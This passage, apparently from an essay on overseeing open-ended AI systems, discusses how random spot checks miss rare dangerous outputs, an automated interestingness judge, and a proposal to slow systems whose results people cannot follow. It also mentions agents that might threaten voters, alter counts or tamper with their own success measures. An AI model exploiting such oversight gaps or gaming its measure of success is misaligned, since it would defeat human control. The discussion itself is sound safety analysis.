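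People also can't check everything. Suppose a system writes 10,000 tasks a day, 20 of them dangerous, and its supervisors read 100 at random. They will miss all 20 on about 82% of days. Most checking therefore has to be automatic, and someone has to decide beforehand what to check for. OMNI-EPIC leaves a similar decision to a language model, but that model judges whether tasks are interesting, and dangerous tasks can be interesting too.

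Hughes and colleagues argue that people can't properly oversee results they don't follow, so developers could instead test regularly whether studying the system's results still helps people predict later ones, and slow the system down when it doesn't. They would lose discoveries beyond human understanding, at least for a while. They would still need a separate check for harm, because a result that people understand, such as the recipe for a poison, can be dangerous.

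### Giving up the rules and keeping the goals

Democratic AI comes closest to a small test of whether people can do this. The players voted after the consequences, so their votes were grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, and none of them had to write a rule.

But the researchers had chosen the goal, and the program could win votes only through payouts. It couldn't threaten a voter, change the count or spend money from outside the game, so nobody had to write rules against those things.

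An agent with a bank account and an internet connection would need many such rules, and each would exclude some strategies, possibly including good ones. People can let the real world determine the result of each action and let the machine search for strategies. But besides choosing a capable agent's goal, they have to say which ways of reaching it are unacceptable and keep the agent away from whatever measures its success.

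The person who sets a goal may not decide how the agent measures and pursues it. When a user types "improve my fitness", the developer still chooses which sensors to use, how complaints change the weights, and which actions the agent may never take. The user may never find out what those choices were.
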